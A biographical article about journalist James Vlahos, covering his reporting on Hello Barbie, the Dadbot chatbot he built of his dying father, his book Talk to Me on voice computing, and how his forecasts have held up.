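# James Vlahos: From Magazine Journalist to Founder of HereAfter AI

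## Magazine journalism and the turn to talking machines, to 2015

James Vlahos is an American magazine journalist who reported on conversational AI, technology that lets a computer interpret what a person says and reply, and later built and sold products that use it. In 2015 he published a long article about a talking Barbie doll. He went on to make the Dadbot, a chatbot of his dying father; write *Talk to Me* (2019), a book on voice computing; and found HereAfter AI, a company that recorded people's life stories and let their relatives ask questions about them. Unlike most journalists who write about talking machines, Vlahos also made them, so readers can compare the doubts he raised as a reporter with the choices he made as a founder.

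### Scripted and generative chatbots

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. In a scripted chatbot, writers compose every reply beforehand (or actors record it), and the program picks one by matching what the user says. A generative chatbot can say things nobody wrote or recorded, because it composes new sentences with a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which.

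A child might tell a talking toy that her hamster has escaped and is living behind the fridge. If the toy is scripted, its writers guessed that children would mention pets, so the word "hamster" triggers the line "Hamsters are so cute, what's yours called?" The reply is harmless but ignores the escape. A generative toy could say that she must be worried and suggest leaving out a piece of carrot overnight. It could also suggest that she pull the fridge away from the wall by herself. No writer approved either idea. A script gives the makers control over what the toy says, but the toy can't respond properly to anything they didn't foresee. A language model can, though it may say something they would never have allowed.

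### From the Commodore PET to the magazines

Vlahos first played with chatbots in the 1980s on a Commodore PET, an early personal computer. He earned a journalism degree at the University of Oregon and wrote for The New York Times, Wired, GQ, Popular Science, Popular Mechanics and National Geographic Adventure, according to the notes to a Voicebot podcast, *James Vlahos of Hereafter AI Discusses Avatars That Preserve the Memories*. He covered many other subjects until 2015, when, according to the same notes, he returned to chatbots with the Barbie story.

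Vlahos liked to take part in the stories he covered. When the aviator Steve Fossett vanished in 2007, he joined the search for National Geographic Adventure, where he was a contributing editor. Vlahos (2008) recalled in *Hikers, Racers Mount New Searches For Steve Fossett* that his article had faulted the searchers for relying on planes and four-wheel drives when they needed more hikers. That same winter he wrote about surveillance cameras for Popular Mechanics, and a face-recognition system caught him at the check-in counter of a Chicago hotel, according to *Popular Mechanic's Panopticon* (2007), a blog post by someone whose company made the system.

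The next summer, Vlahos wrote in the New York Times Magazine about psychiatric drugs for animals. *Pill-Popping Pets* (Vlahos, 2008) described a German shepherd named Max who chased his tail for hours, and whose owners hid an antidepressant in ground turkey to make him stop. The article also took up an old dispute about whether animals have feelings. When sceptics doubted that a pacing, hyperventilating dog was really anxious, Nicholas Dodman, a veterinarian at Tufts University, would tell them to give the dog an antianxiety drug and see what happened. The test is less decisive than it sounds, since a drug can change what an animal does without revealing what it felt. *Pets & Prozac*, in The Pet Gazette, reported that Vlahos was cynical at first but changed his mind once he took seriously the idea that a pet could be mentally ill.

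"Is Sitting a Lethal Activity?", from April 2011, was about James Levine, a Mayo Clinic researcher who overfed volunteers and tracked their movements with sensor-fitted underwear. Those who gained weight sat two hours a day longer, on average, than those who did not. Vlahos also had his own calorie-burning charted. Borkowski (2011) quotes a passage in which he traces one spike on the chart to bending down to tie his shoes.

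In January 2012, Scientific American published *Can Machines Predict Where Crimes Are about to Happen?*, the article that best shows Vlahos checking a claim about computers. He rode with a Memphis patrolman through a few blocks that a crime forecast had flagged for burglary. The patrolman chased down a suspect, who proved to be the wrong man. The city credited its forecasting program, Blue CRUSH, with helping to cut serious property and violent crime by 26 percent since 2006. Vlahos pointed out that 2006 had been the worst year of the decade, which made every later year look better by comparison. He compared the average for 2006 to 2010 with the average for the previous five years and found that property crime had fallen by 8 percent and violent crime had risen by 14 percent. Richard Janikowski, the criminologist who had helped to devise the program, conceded that one could "legitimately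 raise questions" about the predictive part.

### Writing a friend in 8,000 lines

After asking what goes on inside Max the tail-chaser, who could not talk, Vlahos wrote about Hello Barbie, a doll that talked but had no inner life. In *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child*, Vlahos (2015) followed the toy company Mattel and its partner ToyTalk through the months before the doll's release. The New York Times Magazine published the article in September 2015.

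The article opens in May, in a mock playroom at Mattel's Imagination Center near Los Angeles. A girl of about seven named Ariana sat down with the doll while half a dozen employees watched from behind one-way glass. The doll asked her name and told her they were going to be great friends. They played a cooking game in which Ariana matched ingredients to recipes. Then, in a more serious voice, the doll said it had argued with its friend Teresa and didn't know what to say to her. Ariana told it to say sorry, and the doll agreed.

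Oren Jacob and Martin Reddy founded ToyTalk, the San Francisco company behind the conversation, in May 2011. Jacob had been chief technical officer of the film studio Pixar, and Reddy its lead software engineer. They were looking for a business idea when Jacob's seven-year-old daughter asked whether she could use Skype to talk to her favourite toy, a stuffed rabbit, and they kept returning to the idea. By 2015 they had raised $30 million and hired nearly 30 people. Their engineers wrote a program called PullString, named after the cord that made mid-century dolls speak, so that people who could not program could script a character's conversations. The company later took the program's name, and Vlahos used the software for the Dadbot.

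Hello Barbie was an entirely scripted chatbot. A child held down the belt buckle and spoke, and a microphone in the necklace sent the recording over Wi-Fi to ToyTalk's servers. Software there turned the speech into text, looked for words it recognised, chose a prepared line and sent it back to the doll, all in less than a second. Sarah Wulfeck, who led Vlahos through the writing, showed him a simple example in which Barbie asks the child how she is. The writers had listed dozens of possible answers; "good", "fine" and similar words bring up "Great! Me, too", and unhappy words bring up an expression of sympathy. Each reply leads to more questions with their own lists of answers, so the conversation branches. The writers had prepared for nearly 200 answers to the question about favourite music. When the child said something unexpected, or the software misheard, the doll used a phrase that fits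 almost anywhere, such as "Really? No way!"

The writers also put "flags" on important questions, and the system stored the answers so Barbie could bring them up days or weeks later. Vlahos called this the doll's "most unnerving power". Wulfeck's examples show why: Barbie should always know that a girl has two moms, and that her grandmother has died, so the doll doesn't mention her.

The doll's personality consisted of about 8,000 lines, recorded by the voice actress Erica Lindbeck. The writing team was small and made up mostly of actors, including two Shakespeareans. In February 2015 none of the lines existed, and Mattel wanted the doll in shops by November, half its usual development time. Its staff still reviewed the script almost word by word. At a June meeting, a marketing manager objected that Barbie greeted girls by calling them beautiful and said she should call them smart instead.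 Someone else struck out "a lover of the literary" as faintly improper, and "cockroach" was also cut. Everyone in the room remembered Teen Talk Barbie, the 1992 doll that told girls "Math class is tough", and the apology that followed.

Mattel had commercial reasons for the hurry. Sales of Barbie products had dropped from $1.3 billion in 2011 to $1 billion in 2014, and the company hoped that a doll that could converse and had flat feet and less makeup would also improve the brand's reputation. Wulfeck described a different ambition to Vlahos: "We are trying to build her personality from scratch into the perfect friend." She expected girls to take the doll into their bedrooms, close the door and ask it things they would never ask an adult, and the team wrote cautious replies to such questions and confidences. If a child said she was being bullied, the doll would tell her to talk to a grown-up.

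### Friendship and imagination

Noel Sharkey, who studies the ethics of robotics at the University of Sheffield, feared that the doll might succeed. He told Vlahos that toy makers would compete to create stronger emotional bonds, and that a child with someone to talk to at any hour might see less reason to make friends, who can annoy and disappoint them. As evidence, he cited his daughter's obsession in the 1990s, when she was about eight, with her Tamagotchi, a virtual pet on a tiny screen. She was so intent on keeping it alive that the family had to take it from her. Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, worried about a relationship in which the child makes all the demands and owes nothing in return. ToyTalk had programmed Barbie to ignore insults, on the theory that a reaction encourages more of them.

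Kahn had run an experiment in which 90 children and teenagers played a game with a robot called Robovie until an adult interrupted and led the robot to a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair and that it was scared. Nearly 90 percent of the young people agreed with the robot's protests, and more than half thought it was wrong to put it in the closet. Children evidently respond to such machines as more than gadgets, but neither this experiment nor one family's experience with a Tamagotchi shows whether they would give up human friends for one.

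Tracy Gleason, a psychologist at Wellesley College who studies imaginary companions, worried more that children would imagine too little with the doll than that they would imagine too much. A child can change an invented friend's age, sex or interests at will, but Mattel had already decided who Hello Barbie was. As a result, Gleason wrote in an email quoted in Wellesley College's *Professor Tracy Gleason Spoke With The New York Times Magazine*, the doll could not become whatever a child wanted or grow up along with her, and its script would teach children what to care about and which replies are appropriate.

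Nobody from Mattel or ToyTalk replies directly to Gleason in the article, but their comments elsewhere in it partly answer her. They did not deny sending messages to children, but thought the messages were good. Julia Pistor, a Mattel vice president, said the subtext for girls was that they need not be perfect and could be "messy and flawed and silly". Wulfeck compared the writing to improvising with a partner who could be anybody, which suggests that she saw the child as a co-author. Gleason's first point still holds, since the child could only choose among branches that somebody else had written.

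One of the August test sessions supports her view rather well. Barbie asked a seven-year-old named Tiara to name something nice her sister had done for her. Tiara said there was nothing. When Barbie pressed her, she admitted that her sister had helped with a project and then destroyed it. The doll cheerfully asked for more, then asked whether Tiara had told her sister lately how cool she was. The writers wanted to teach a lesson about sisters, and the program could not detect that this girl was in no mood for it. Yet Tiara and the other girls that day, seven of them aged six to eight, all said afterwards that they had enjoyed talking to Barbie and that she was a good listener. Twenty minutes in the manufacturer's playroom is long enough to show that children like a toy, but far too short to show how months with it would affect their friendships or their play.

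### Who else was listening

The loudest public argument about the doll was over privacy. Vlahos gave the subject little room in his article, but he also appeared in a segment of the radio programme Science Friday that discussed the doll's privacy problems. In March 2015 the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, an American advocacy group, published *Child Advocates Mobilize to Stop Mattel's Eavesdropping "Hello Barbie"*, demanding that Mattel halt the doll. In November it began a public campaign with *Advocates Say "Hell No Barbie" to Stop Mattel from Spying on Kids*, objecting that ToyTalk employees would listen to children's private conversations and that unnamed third parties would receive them.

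Jacob replied that ToyTalk would use the recordings only to improve the product, for instance by making speech recognition work better on children's voices, and never for marketing, Snopes (2015) reported. Snopes judged the doll no riskier than an iPad or a smart television. The doll recorded only while a child held down its belt buckle, which supports that comparison, but unlike a television it could ask a seven-year-old whether she had ever felt jealous and keep the answer. According to press reports that Santa Clara University (2015) collected, ToyTalk stored conversations for two years after a child last used the doll or a parent last opened the account. It promised parents full control over them. None of this contradicts the campaigners, who objected to the listening and the storing as well as to any advertising.

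Larry's World's *Digital parents of 'Hello Barbie' say she talks and listens to kids* reported that, after the release, ToyTalk also said it neither asked for nor stored identifying details such as a child's name. In May, the prototype had begun by asking Ariana for her name. The Larry's World page also relayed reports of security flaws, including that the doll's companion software would connect a phone to any unsecured Wi-Fi network with "Barbie" in its name.

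Mattel later discontinued Hello Barbie. By 2026 the debate about children who befriend chatbots has shifted to generative ones, whose replies no one reviews in advance, and it remains unsettled. Gleason's complaint about a fixed script applies less to a program that will play any character a child proposes. Sharkey's concern about a companion who is always available and never disappoints is more relevant to these chatbots than it was to a doll with 8,000 lines.

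## The Dadbot, 2016 to 2017

In 2016, the year after the Barbie article appeared, Vlahos's 80-year-old father, John, learned that he had stage IV lung cancer. The family had to decide how to use the months he had left, and Vlahos's brother suggested an oral history, according to Scroll.in's *A man made a chat-bot of his dying father to preserve*. Vlahos recorded his father talking about his whole life, and the transcript ran to 91,970 words on 203 pages.

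John Vlahos's life gave his son plenty of material for the Dadbot. He had been sports editor of Berkeley's student newspaper, managing partner of a major law firm, an actor, a stadium announcer and a volunteer tour guide in San Francisco, according to IBTimes UK's *Say hello to Dadbot*. As a boy he had a rabbit called Papa Demoskopoulos. He told jokes his son had heard a hundred times, and when he thought somebody was getting too grand he said "well, hot dribbling spit!" He died in February 2017.

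Reports differ on how long Vlahos and his father talked. InsideHook's *How a Son Built an AI-Powered Chatbot of His Dead Father* (2017) gives 12 hours of recordings and Scroll.in gives more than a dozen one-hour sessions, but IBTimes UK gives dozens of hours. The 91,970-word transcript supports the lower figure. Over 12 hours, it comes to about 128 words a minute, an ordinary pace for conversation. Over 36 hours, it would be about 43 words a minute, much slower than normal conversation. Unless Vlahos left most of the tapes untranscribed, a dozen hours or slightly more is about right.

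At first he meant to put the pages on a shelf. He later told Bryce (2023) that they were "a great, but inert resource", and he wanted something he could talk to. He knew PullString's software from the Barbie story, and he learned that the company was about to release it to the public. He had no training as a programmer, but the software didn't require any.

### From transcript to conversation

The Dadbot was a chatbot with the same kind of branching script as Hello Barbie, but Vlahos wrote it by himself. In Texas Public Radio's interview *Creating A 'Dadbot' To Talk With A Dead Father*, he explained that he typed in every line and every reaction to it that he could think of. He arranged the stories as chapters of his father's life, and a conversation began with a short greeting, then moved to one of the chapters.

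If the bot mentioned the rabbit, a grandchild might ask its name, ask what became of it, or say that rabbits are boring. Vlahos would have to write a reply to each and guess the different ways a child might phrase the same question. This helps explain why the programming took him nearly a year.

He built the bot's lines from phrases in the transcript. The bot sometimes offered a story or a joke unprompted, and it adjusted its replies to how the other person said they felt. It also kept track of who it was talking to. In a Wired video described by Scroll.in, the bot introduces itself as "John James Vlahos, Esquire" and asks for a name. Vlahos answers that he is the eldest son, Jamie, and the bot greets him as "the Botmaster". When his mother tried the bot, it brought up holidays she and John had taken decades earlier.

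Writing lines for particular people partly addresses a difficulty that Lysa Toye, a grief counsellor in Toronto, raised in McLeod (2019), *Will Our Data Lead Us To The Virtual Afterlife?*. People show different sides of themselves to their spouse, children and friends, and Toye did not see how anyone could combine these in a single version of a person. She was talking about bots made from online messages, but interviews are also one-sided, and John Vlahos was speaking only to his family on the tapes.

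The Dadbot ran on Facebook Messenger and communicated almost entirely in text. PullString later added support for audio replies, which Vlahos used for clips of his father telling stories and singing. Greek Reporter's *The Greek American Who Turned His Dead Father Into a Chatbot* and Larimer County Genealogical Society's *Talk With Your Dead Loved Ones*, however, describe the bot as speaking in John's voice, and Pretend Radio described a combination of voice, chat and photographs. All three also covered the company Vlahos founded afterwards, whose product did use recorded voices, and they probably confused the Dadbot with that product. In 2017 Vlahos had to read the Dadbot's messages aloud so that radio listeners could follow.

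Vlahos began the Dadbot in 2016 and had a version to show his parents while John was alive. Accounts of the date also differ. TNW's *How tech is defying death and turning our loved ones into Alexa-powered* (2020) dated the Dadbot to 2016, but the introduction to the Texas Public Radio interview described Vlahos putting the recordings into the software after his father's death. He kept improving it after February 2017, and was surprised to find he wanted to work on it more than before.

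### "Please sing me a song"

During the radio interview, Vlahos opened Messenger on his phone and told the bot that he was back. "Jamie, I thought I smelled something suspicious in the air," it replied. After a "how are you doing?", he told it that he was pretty busy. The bot answered that life does not always "allow you to take a breather" and that it was, "in the words of the Greek poet", "just swell". Then he asked for a song. The bot wrote "go Bears", and listeners heard John Vlahos himself singing a Berkeley song about beating Stanford. Afterward, the bot asked what the audience thought.

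The software could do all this without understanding any of it. Any writer would expect "busy" as an answer to "how are you doing?", and the joke about the Greek poet would work equally well for a user who was bored or cheerful. The software could recognise a request for a song from the word "sing" alone. The closing question also steered the user towards answers that Vlahos had prepared for. The personality came entirely from the phrasing and the recording, and the interviewer said she could hear John's sense of humour.

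Alta magazine reported two harder questions that Vlahos asked the bot. When he asked where it was now, it replied that it supposed it existed "somewhere on a computer server in San Francisco", a frank answer he had written because he foresaw the question. When he asked "Do you love me?", it replied, "Whoops, I missed you there." This was a stock line for words the software could not match, like Barbie's "Really? No way!", and it was an especially bad reply to that question. Vlahos could have added a better one in a few minutes, but he could not have written answers to everything a grieving person might ask.

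At the time, software that learned from a person's messages did worse. Andrew Louis, a Toronto computer scientist, told McLeod that he had trained a neural network on his own teenage chat logs, and that for a long while it answered nearly everything with "ya". After more training it answered with "lol", often at the wrong moment. Vlahos also objected that people's texts are mostly about being home at six and picking up milk, so a bot made from them would be a distorted copy even if the technology worked. Language models can now write fluently in almost anyone's manner, but they still can't recover a story that nobody wrote down or recorded, which is a good reason to do the interviews.

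### What the family made of it

From the start, Vlahos was afraid that a failed bot would cheapen his memories of his father, or that it would resemble John just enough to give the family "the creeps". He expected it to be at best a "paltry low-resolution representation" of the man, a phrase from *Talk to Me* quoted in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf* (2019), though he thought he could teach it some of John's charm and humour. He went ahead because it would be "better than nothing", which he admitted sounded like a cop-out. His parents had never used a chatbot, but they liked the idea of passing on the stories this way and gave him their blessing.

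He eventually showed them the bot. In *Dadbot*, the Slashdot user theodp (2017) quoted the passage of the Wired essay in which Vlahos asks his father whether it comforts him that something will be able to tell his stories when he is gone. Vlahos called this a leading question as he asked it. "I know all of this shit," John said, with a little wave at the facts in the machine. But he took comfort in knowing that it would share them with the family, especially his seven grandchildren, who would not otherwise know any of it. "So this is great," he said. John was tired and his son had spent months on the present, so he was unlikely to say that he disliked it, and his praise is weak evidence of what he thought. It is more telling that he saw the bot's value for his grandchildren even though it told him nothing new.

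By 2019 Vlahos's children were asking the Dadbot about the family's life in Greece and listening to their grandfather sing "Me and My Shadow". Vlahos said it had given the whole family great solace.

Vlahos was consistently modest about the Dadbot. "My real dad is gone," he said on the radio in 2017, and he and the family had to mourn that. He said the bot "shares nice memories of him", and he checked in with it about once a week, usually ending up with a smile or a tear. He told the CBC programme *As It Happens* that it could make his father feel closer, but that at other times he was painfully aware of talking to a program he had written. Three years later, he told TNW that he enjoyed the conversations more than he had at first, because he had forgotten some of what the bot knew and it could surprise him.

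Vlahos drew some of his comfort from building the bot. He told McLeod that the work was part of his grieving, since he went through his father's life chapter by chapter and had to work out how John would have responded to teasing. A relative who received a finished bot wouldn't go through that process, so Vlahos's experience may be a poor guide to theirs.

### Letting go, and words he never said

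Many readers thought the project unhealthy. In the discussion under theodp's post, one commenter wrote that letting go is the hardest thing, called the bot "an emotional torture device", and thought a written biography would be sounder. Another thought Vlahos should have spent the time with his father instead of at a computer. That criticism is partly fair about the months of programming, but not about the interviews, which were time with his father. Others were sympathetic. A 63-year-old man, whose late father had been a salesman and preacher full of stories, wrote that he had almost cried at work over the essay and wished he had recorded his father.

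In 2020, Vlahos told TNW that the main objection he heard was that such grieving is "unnatural". He said he understood the concern, but that people had always used technology to remember their dead, from writing to photographs and films, and a bot was an interactive way of doing the same. He thought it helped that vivid details stayed vivid and death became "at least slightly less final". He also conceded that one had to judge case by case whether a survivor's relationship with the bot was healthy.

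The concession matters because a chatbot, unlike a photograph, replies. Vlahos's own experience is somewhat reassuring, since he continued to say plainly that his father was dead and used the bot about once a week. But he is one man, and he knew how every reply worked. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study of other mourners, which suggests that such bots can console people even when they get facts wrong, and that emotional fit may matter more than accuracy in making them feel real. This short-term comfort supports Vlahos's case, but it does not show whether someone who keeps up the conversation for years finds it harder to accept the loss.

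Another worry was that the bot misrepresents the dead. When one Slashdot reader compared the Dadbot to a photograph, another replied that a photograph faithfully records how a person looked, at least from one angle, whereas a machine stringing recordings together is a "caricature". In 2020, Vlahos said that a bot should make clear that it is not the real person, and that he felt more comfortable when it used words the person had recorded or written. He called synthesizing new responses "deceptive".

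The Dadbot does well by the first of these standards, as its remark about the server in San Francisco shows, but only fairly well by the second. The song is John himself singing. But Vlahos spent months writing scripts around his father's phrases, and "Ah, the Botmaster" is very unlikely to have come from an interview about John's life. Vlahos was inventing lines for his father, though affectionate ones. This is easier to accept because John had given the interviews for his family, had seen the bot and had approved of it, and because a son who knew him well chose every line.

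Roman Mazurenko had no such say in the chatbot that his friend Eugenia Kuyda made of him in 2016, after he died in a car accident. When an acquaintance asked it whether God and the soul exist, it said no, "Only sadness", according to The MIT Press Reader's *Chatting With the Dead*. Alta reported that his mother valued the bot and said that reading what he thought about different subjects was helping her to know him better. She was treating its replies as evidence about her son, and for a reader like her, a bot that feels real but gets things wrong is a serious problem. The study that Hulick described should worry both Vlahos's critics and his admirers.

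### Letters from strangers

Wired published "A Son's Race to Give His Dying Father Artificial Immortality" in July 2017 as the cover story of its August issue. Besides the NPR and CBC interviews, Vlahos discussed the bot on the Los Angeles station KCRW (Brand, 2017, *Dadbot*), and the radio show Snap Judgment told the story that December (WNYC, 2017, *Dadbot*). People repeatedly brought up "Be Right Back", a 2013 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a woman orders a bot of her dead partner, withdraws from the living people around her, and finds that the copy is not enough. Vlahos's weekly check-ins were far from this, but the episode had already shaped how audiences expected such a project to end.

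The readers who wrote to Vlahos were less wary, and several wanted bots of their own. He told McLeod that none of his earlier projects had touched people in the same way. One dying man hoped to leave something for his children, and a woman who had lost her son in a car accident wanted something to help her remember him. Vlahos's method depended on recorded interviews like those John Vlahos had given, so it could still work for the man but not for the woman's son.

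## Talk to Me and the case about voice computing, 2017 to 2019

While strangers were writing to Vlahos about the Dadbot, he was working on a book about the industry behind it. KCRW, the Los Angeles station that had interviewed him, listed it as *Talk to Me: Inside Silicon Valley's Quest for Conversation*, probably a working title. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published the book in March 2019 with the subtitle *How Voice Computing Will Transform the Way We Live, Work, and Think*. The British edition, from Random House Business, was subtitled *Amazon, Google, Apple and the Race for Voice-Controlled AI*. Vlahos narrated the audiobook. He also made The Voice Computing Book, an add-on program for Amazon's assistant Alexa, according to DataTalk (2019), and the publishers invited readers to chat with him through it.

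The book's central claim is that speaking will replace typing, clicking and swiping as the main way people use computers. According to the blog review *Talk to Me by James Vlahos* (2019), Vlahos placed this change in a series that ran from mainframes through desktops and internet search to mobile phones. He argued that because everyone already knows how to talk, a computer that understood speech well enough would hardly feel like an interface. Theodore Kinni's review in strategy+business, *Conversational computing* (2019), quotes him calling the arrival of voice computing "a watershed moment in human history".

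Vlahos's *Talk to Me* has eleven chapters in three parts. "Competition" covers the companies and includes the story of Steve Jobs phoning Dag Kittlaus, whose start-up made Siri, 37 days in a row in 2010 until Kittlaus agreed to sell to Apple, reportedly for $150 million to $200 million. "Innovation" explains the technology. "Revolution" covers the consequences in chapters called "Friends", "Oracles", "Overseers" and "Immortals", the last of which includes the Dadbot.

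Several magazine articles overlap with the book. Two of its stories came from the 2015 Barbie article and the 2017 Wired essay. *Amazon Alexa and the Search for the One Perfect Answer*, which Wired ran in February 2019, warns of "Orwellian control of knowledge", a phrase that also appears in one reader's notes on the book. Discover published an excerpt about the personalities of voice assistants that April. Vlahos's most specific forecasts are in a separate article he wrote for Consumer Reports the week the book came out.

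### Teaching a machine to answer

In The Verge's interview *Writer James Vlahos explains how voice computing will change the way we* (2019), Vlahos described four steps Alexa takes when someone asks what it's like outside. Speech recognition turns the sound into words. Natural-language understanding works out what the words mean, in this case that the speaker wants the local forecast. Natural-language generation puts the forecast into a sentence, and speech synthesis turns the sentence into sound. He said each step was very difficult because the computer needed some grasp of how people and the world work.

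By 2019 the first step, recognizing the words, worked well. Google reported in 2017 that its software got fewer than 5 percent of words wrong, compared with about 4 percent for human transcription services, according to Shih's *Voice Revolution*, a report for librarians. Much of the improvement came from deep learning, in which a layered network of simple mathematical functions adjusts itself to fit huge numbers of examples instead of following rules written by people.

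Conversation was much harder. Amazon offered a prize to university teams whose chatbots could talk coherently with people for 20 minutes. The 2017 winner, from the University of Washington, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds, and the 2018 winner, from the University of California, Davis, averaged 9 minutes 59 seconds. Vlahos devoted a chapter to such contests, and the blog review *Talk To Me by James Vlahos* (2020) concluded from it that the entrants still needed human scripting alongside machine learning.

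Vlahos tried one of the more advanced products himself. He told Google's assistant to book a table for two at a restaurant near his home, and it telephoned the restaurant. When he called the hostess to ask how the call had gone, she said the caller had identified itself as Google Assistant and had been "polite but awkward", and that she had a table reserved for Yasmine Bauhaus. Vlahos observed in *How Voice Computing Will Change Your Life* that the same sort of mistake would matter far more in a call about blood test results.

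When The Verge asked Vlahos which advances excited him, he chose neural networks trained on film subtitles and Reddit threads that could compose their own replies. These were early generative chatbots, and he was right to single them out. Boris Katz, whose work at MIT helped lead to virtual assistants, was gloomier about the assistants in March 2019. MIT Technology Review headlined its interview with him *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (2019), adding in the headline that they needed a new approach to AI.

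### One answer in place of ten links

Vlahos's most important warning was about search. William Tunstall-Pedoe, whose company Amazon bought to help Alexa answer questions, told him that "You can't provide ten blue links by voice." People don't want to listen to a list of web pages, so the assistant has to give one answer, chosen by the company behind it. Vlahos worried that people would stop looking further. They might never hear a competing view or learn whether the answer was trustworthy, and a calm, confident voice would make them less likely to ask. He told The Verge that if a handful of companies supplied most of the answers, they would have "enormous gatekeeper power", and that such control over information had rarely been good for democracy.

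People at Amazon described the same change as an achievement. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, told Fortune that a search engine leaves its users to choose from a set of results, whereas Alexa "tells you the answer."

One could object that Google also decided which ten links came first, and that people want a single answer to many questions. Vlahos's own examples, the height of the basketball player Giannis Antetokounmpo and the temperature of the sun's core, are questions of this kind. His warning applies to disputed questions, where a list at least shows that other answers exist. The harm from single answers therefore depends on how often people ask an assistant disputed questions, and his article gives no figure for that.

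Shih's report supports the part of the argument about secrecy. Amazon did not say which sources Alexa used for which kinds of question, or how it ranked them. In September 2019 it began asking the public to answer questions that Alexa could not, in up to 300 characters. Testers found that some of the replies were inaccurate or silly, or contained advertising. An Alexa owner who heard one of these replies in the usual voice would have had little reason to doubt it.

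Publishers had a different problem, because websites funded by advertising need visitors, and a person who has heard the answer has no reason to visit. The 2020 blog review took from the book that voice might weaken advertising as a way to fund information. The assistants' makers did pay some sources. Amazon had licensing agreements with hundreds of them, and Google and Amazon each gave Wikipedia's parent foundation about a million dollars in 2018. But unlike advertising income from visitors, licences and donations depend on the company's goodwill.

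Vlahos similarly argued that voice shopping would favour brands that people remember to ask for by name, such as Heinz ketchup. If a customer asked for AA batteries without naming a brand, the assistant's maker could choose what to offer first, and many of the experts he interviewed expected Google and Amazon to sell that position to advertisers. "You're buying what Amazon tells you to buy," said Adam Marchick, an entrepreneur and investor in the field.

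### Microphones and companions

Vlahos was calmer about privacy. He told The Verge that the concerns were very real but it was unfair to single out voice devices, because a company that wanted to abuse its access to his home could do so just as well through his computer. He acknowledged that people use smart speakers in different settings, such as the kitchen. Kinni, the strategy+business reviewer, usually kept his speaker muted so its maker's employees couldn't listen in, but even then he was "not completely reassured."

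Vlahos's reporting on Microsoft gives a reason to worry more than he did. In *How Scientists Are Bringing Our AI Assistants to Life*, Vlahos (2019) described how a team under Jonathan Foster, a former screenwriter, designed the company's assistant, Cortana, to be warm but professional, fond of *Star Trek*, and able to speak a little Klingon. The charm had a practical purpose. Cortana could do more with access to people's calendars, emails and locations, and Microsoft's research indicated that people who liked her personality would be less likely to suspect her of misusing that information. Marcus Ash, a product manager, added that personality would get people to talk to her more, providing data to train the system. A laptop can collect just as much data, but its owner has no similar reason to trust it.

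People easily became attached to machines. In a Georgia Tech study of people who owned Roombas, disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaners, nearly two-thirds said the machines had intentions, feelings or personality traits. Three listed their Roombas, with names and ages, as members of the household. Amazon reported that more than half of people's interactions with Alexa were for fun or company rather than for practical tasks. The designers Vlahos met insisted that they weren't pretending to have made a living thing. When he asked the assistants whether they were alive, Siri replied, "I'm not sure that matters." Google's assistant answered most directly, saying that he was made of cells and it was made of code.

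Vlahos thought that children and the elderly would be the "guinea pigs", since both were likely to turn to a machine for company and some would find it hard to remember that it wasn't alive. He told The Verge that the "dark scenario" was that people would seek out one another less. Noel Sharkey had said much the same about Hello Barbie. But Vlahos was sometimes more optimistic, because people already spent hours in front of computers and talking was a more human way to spend them than swiping.

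He was similarly torn about using chatbots for therapy. Woebot, a chatbot that used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, had reduced symptoms of depression in a study that its maker funded. Its founder, Alison Darcy, thought that human therapists were better, but that a chatbot was better than nothing in the middle of the night. Vlahos worried that it might give people with serious problems just enough comfort to keep them from getting proper help. A study of whether users' symptoms improve can't rule this out, because it doesn't show what they would have done without the app.

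Most assistants had female voices by default. The 2020 blog review credits Vlahos with showing that this was not a patriarchal plot, because the companies' research had found that people preferred female voices. That finding explains the companies' choice but doesn't answer critics who think a world full of obedient female assistants is bad for women, whatever customers prefer. Vlahos expected more arguments of this sort, including about race, and told The Verge that only Amazon would admit its assistant had a gender.

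### The reviews

Publishers Weekly found the case for a great disruption in *Talk to Me* convincing and praised Vlahos for making technical matters easy to follow. Kinni called the book a must-read, but he thought its description of voice depended on the technology being "optimally realized", and that it was far from that state. He mostly used his own speaker for weather forecasts and the Grateful Dead. The New York Times review, which the Minnesota Star Tribune reprinted, praised the research. It found the stories of Eliza, the first chatbot, and of a programmer who helped create Siri fascinating, but far less so than the psychological questions that the Dadbot raised.

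The harshest comments came from ordinary readers. On Goodreads, one who liked Vlahos's *Talk To Me* (2019) said it oversold conversational interfaces, especially in the introduction. Another found it big and boring, with too many interviews and descriptions of meeting rooms, and complained that it lacked the author's opinions and any serious critical insight. The complaint about missing opinions and insight goes too far, given what Vlahos wrote about single answers. The complaint about overselling is more justified. Many of his forecasts came from people who were building or investing in voice products, and he tended to question whether their plans were wise more than whether they would succeed. He had checked the police's crime figures himself in Memphis in 2012, and he should have checked the sales forecasts as well.

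### The forecasts by 2026

Two of the forecasts Vlahos passed on in Consumer Reports gave figures for 2022. Experts said that up to half of all searches might be spoken by then, and a market research firm expected Americans' shopping by voice to grow from $2 billion in 2017 to $40 billion in 2022, or about 82 percent a year. Amazon's statement that its customers had done three times more voice shopping in 2018 seemed consistent with that forecast, but the multiple means little without the starting amount. A survey that Shih cites put the number of Americans who used a voice assistant at least monthly at 110 million in 2019, up 9.5 percent in a year. At that rate there would have been about 144 million by 2022, well under half the population, and many of them would have used the assistant to set timers.

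The assistants did not become indispensable. The New York Times' *How Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant Lost the A.I. Race* blamed clunky design and miscalculations, which left room for chatbots. The breakthrough chatbot, ChatGPT, came from OpenAI, which was not part of the race between Amazon, Google and Apple advertised in the book's British subtitle. Vlahos had expected the ease of speaking to win people over, but when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people were happy to type to a program that could answer them. He had partly conceded this to The Verge, saying that anyone who wanted pure efficiency might be better off with a phone or a desktop.

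Voice computing may still succeed. The Currency's *Our gadgets finally speak human and tech will never be the same* reports that people now talk to their gadgets constantly. Hundreds of millions of Alexa devices support Alexa+, which uses generative AI, and Apple has turned to Google for the technology behind a new Siri. Katz was right that the old assistants needed a new approach. But the number of devices that can run Alexa+ doesn't show how many people have given up typing, and Vlahos's central claim remains unproven seven years later.

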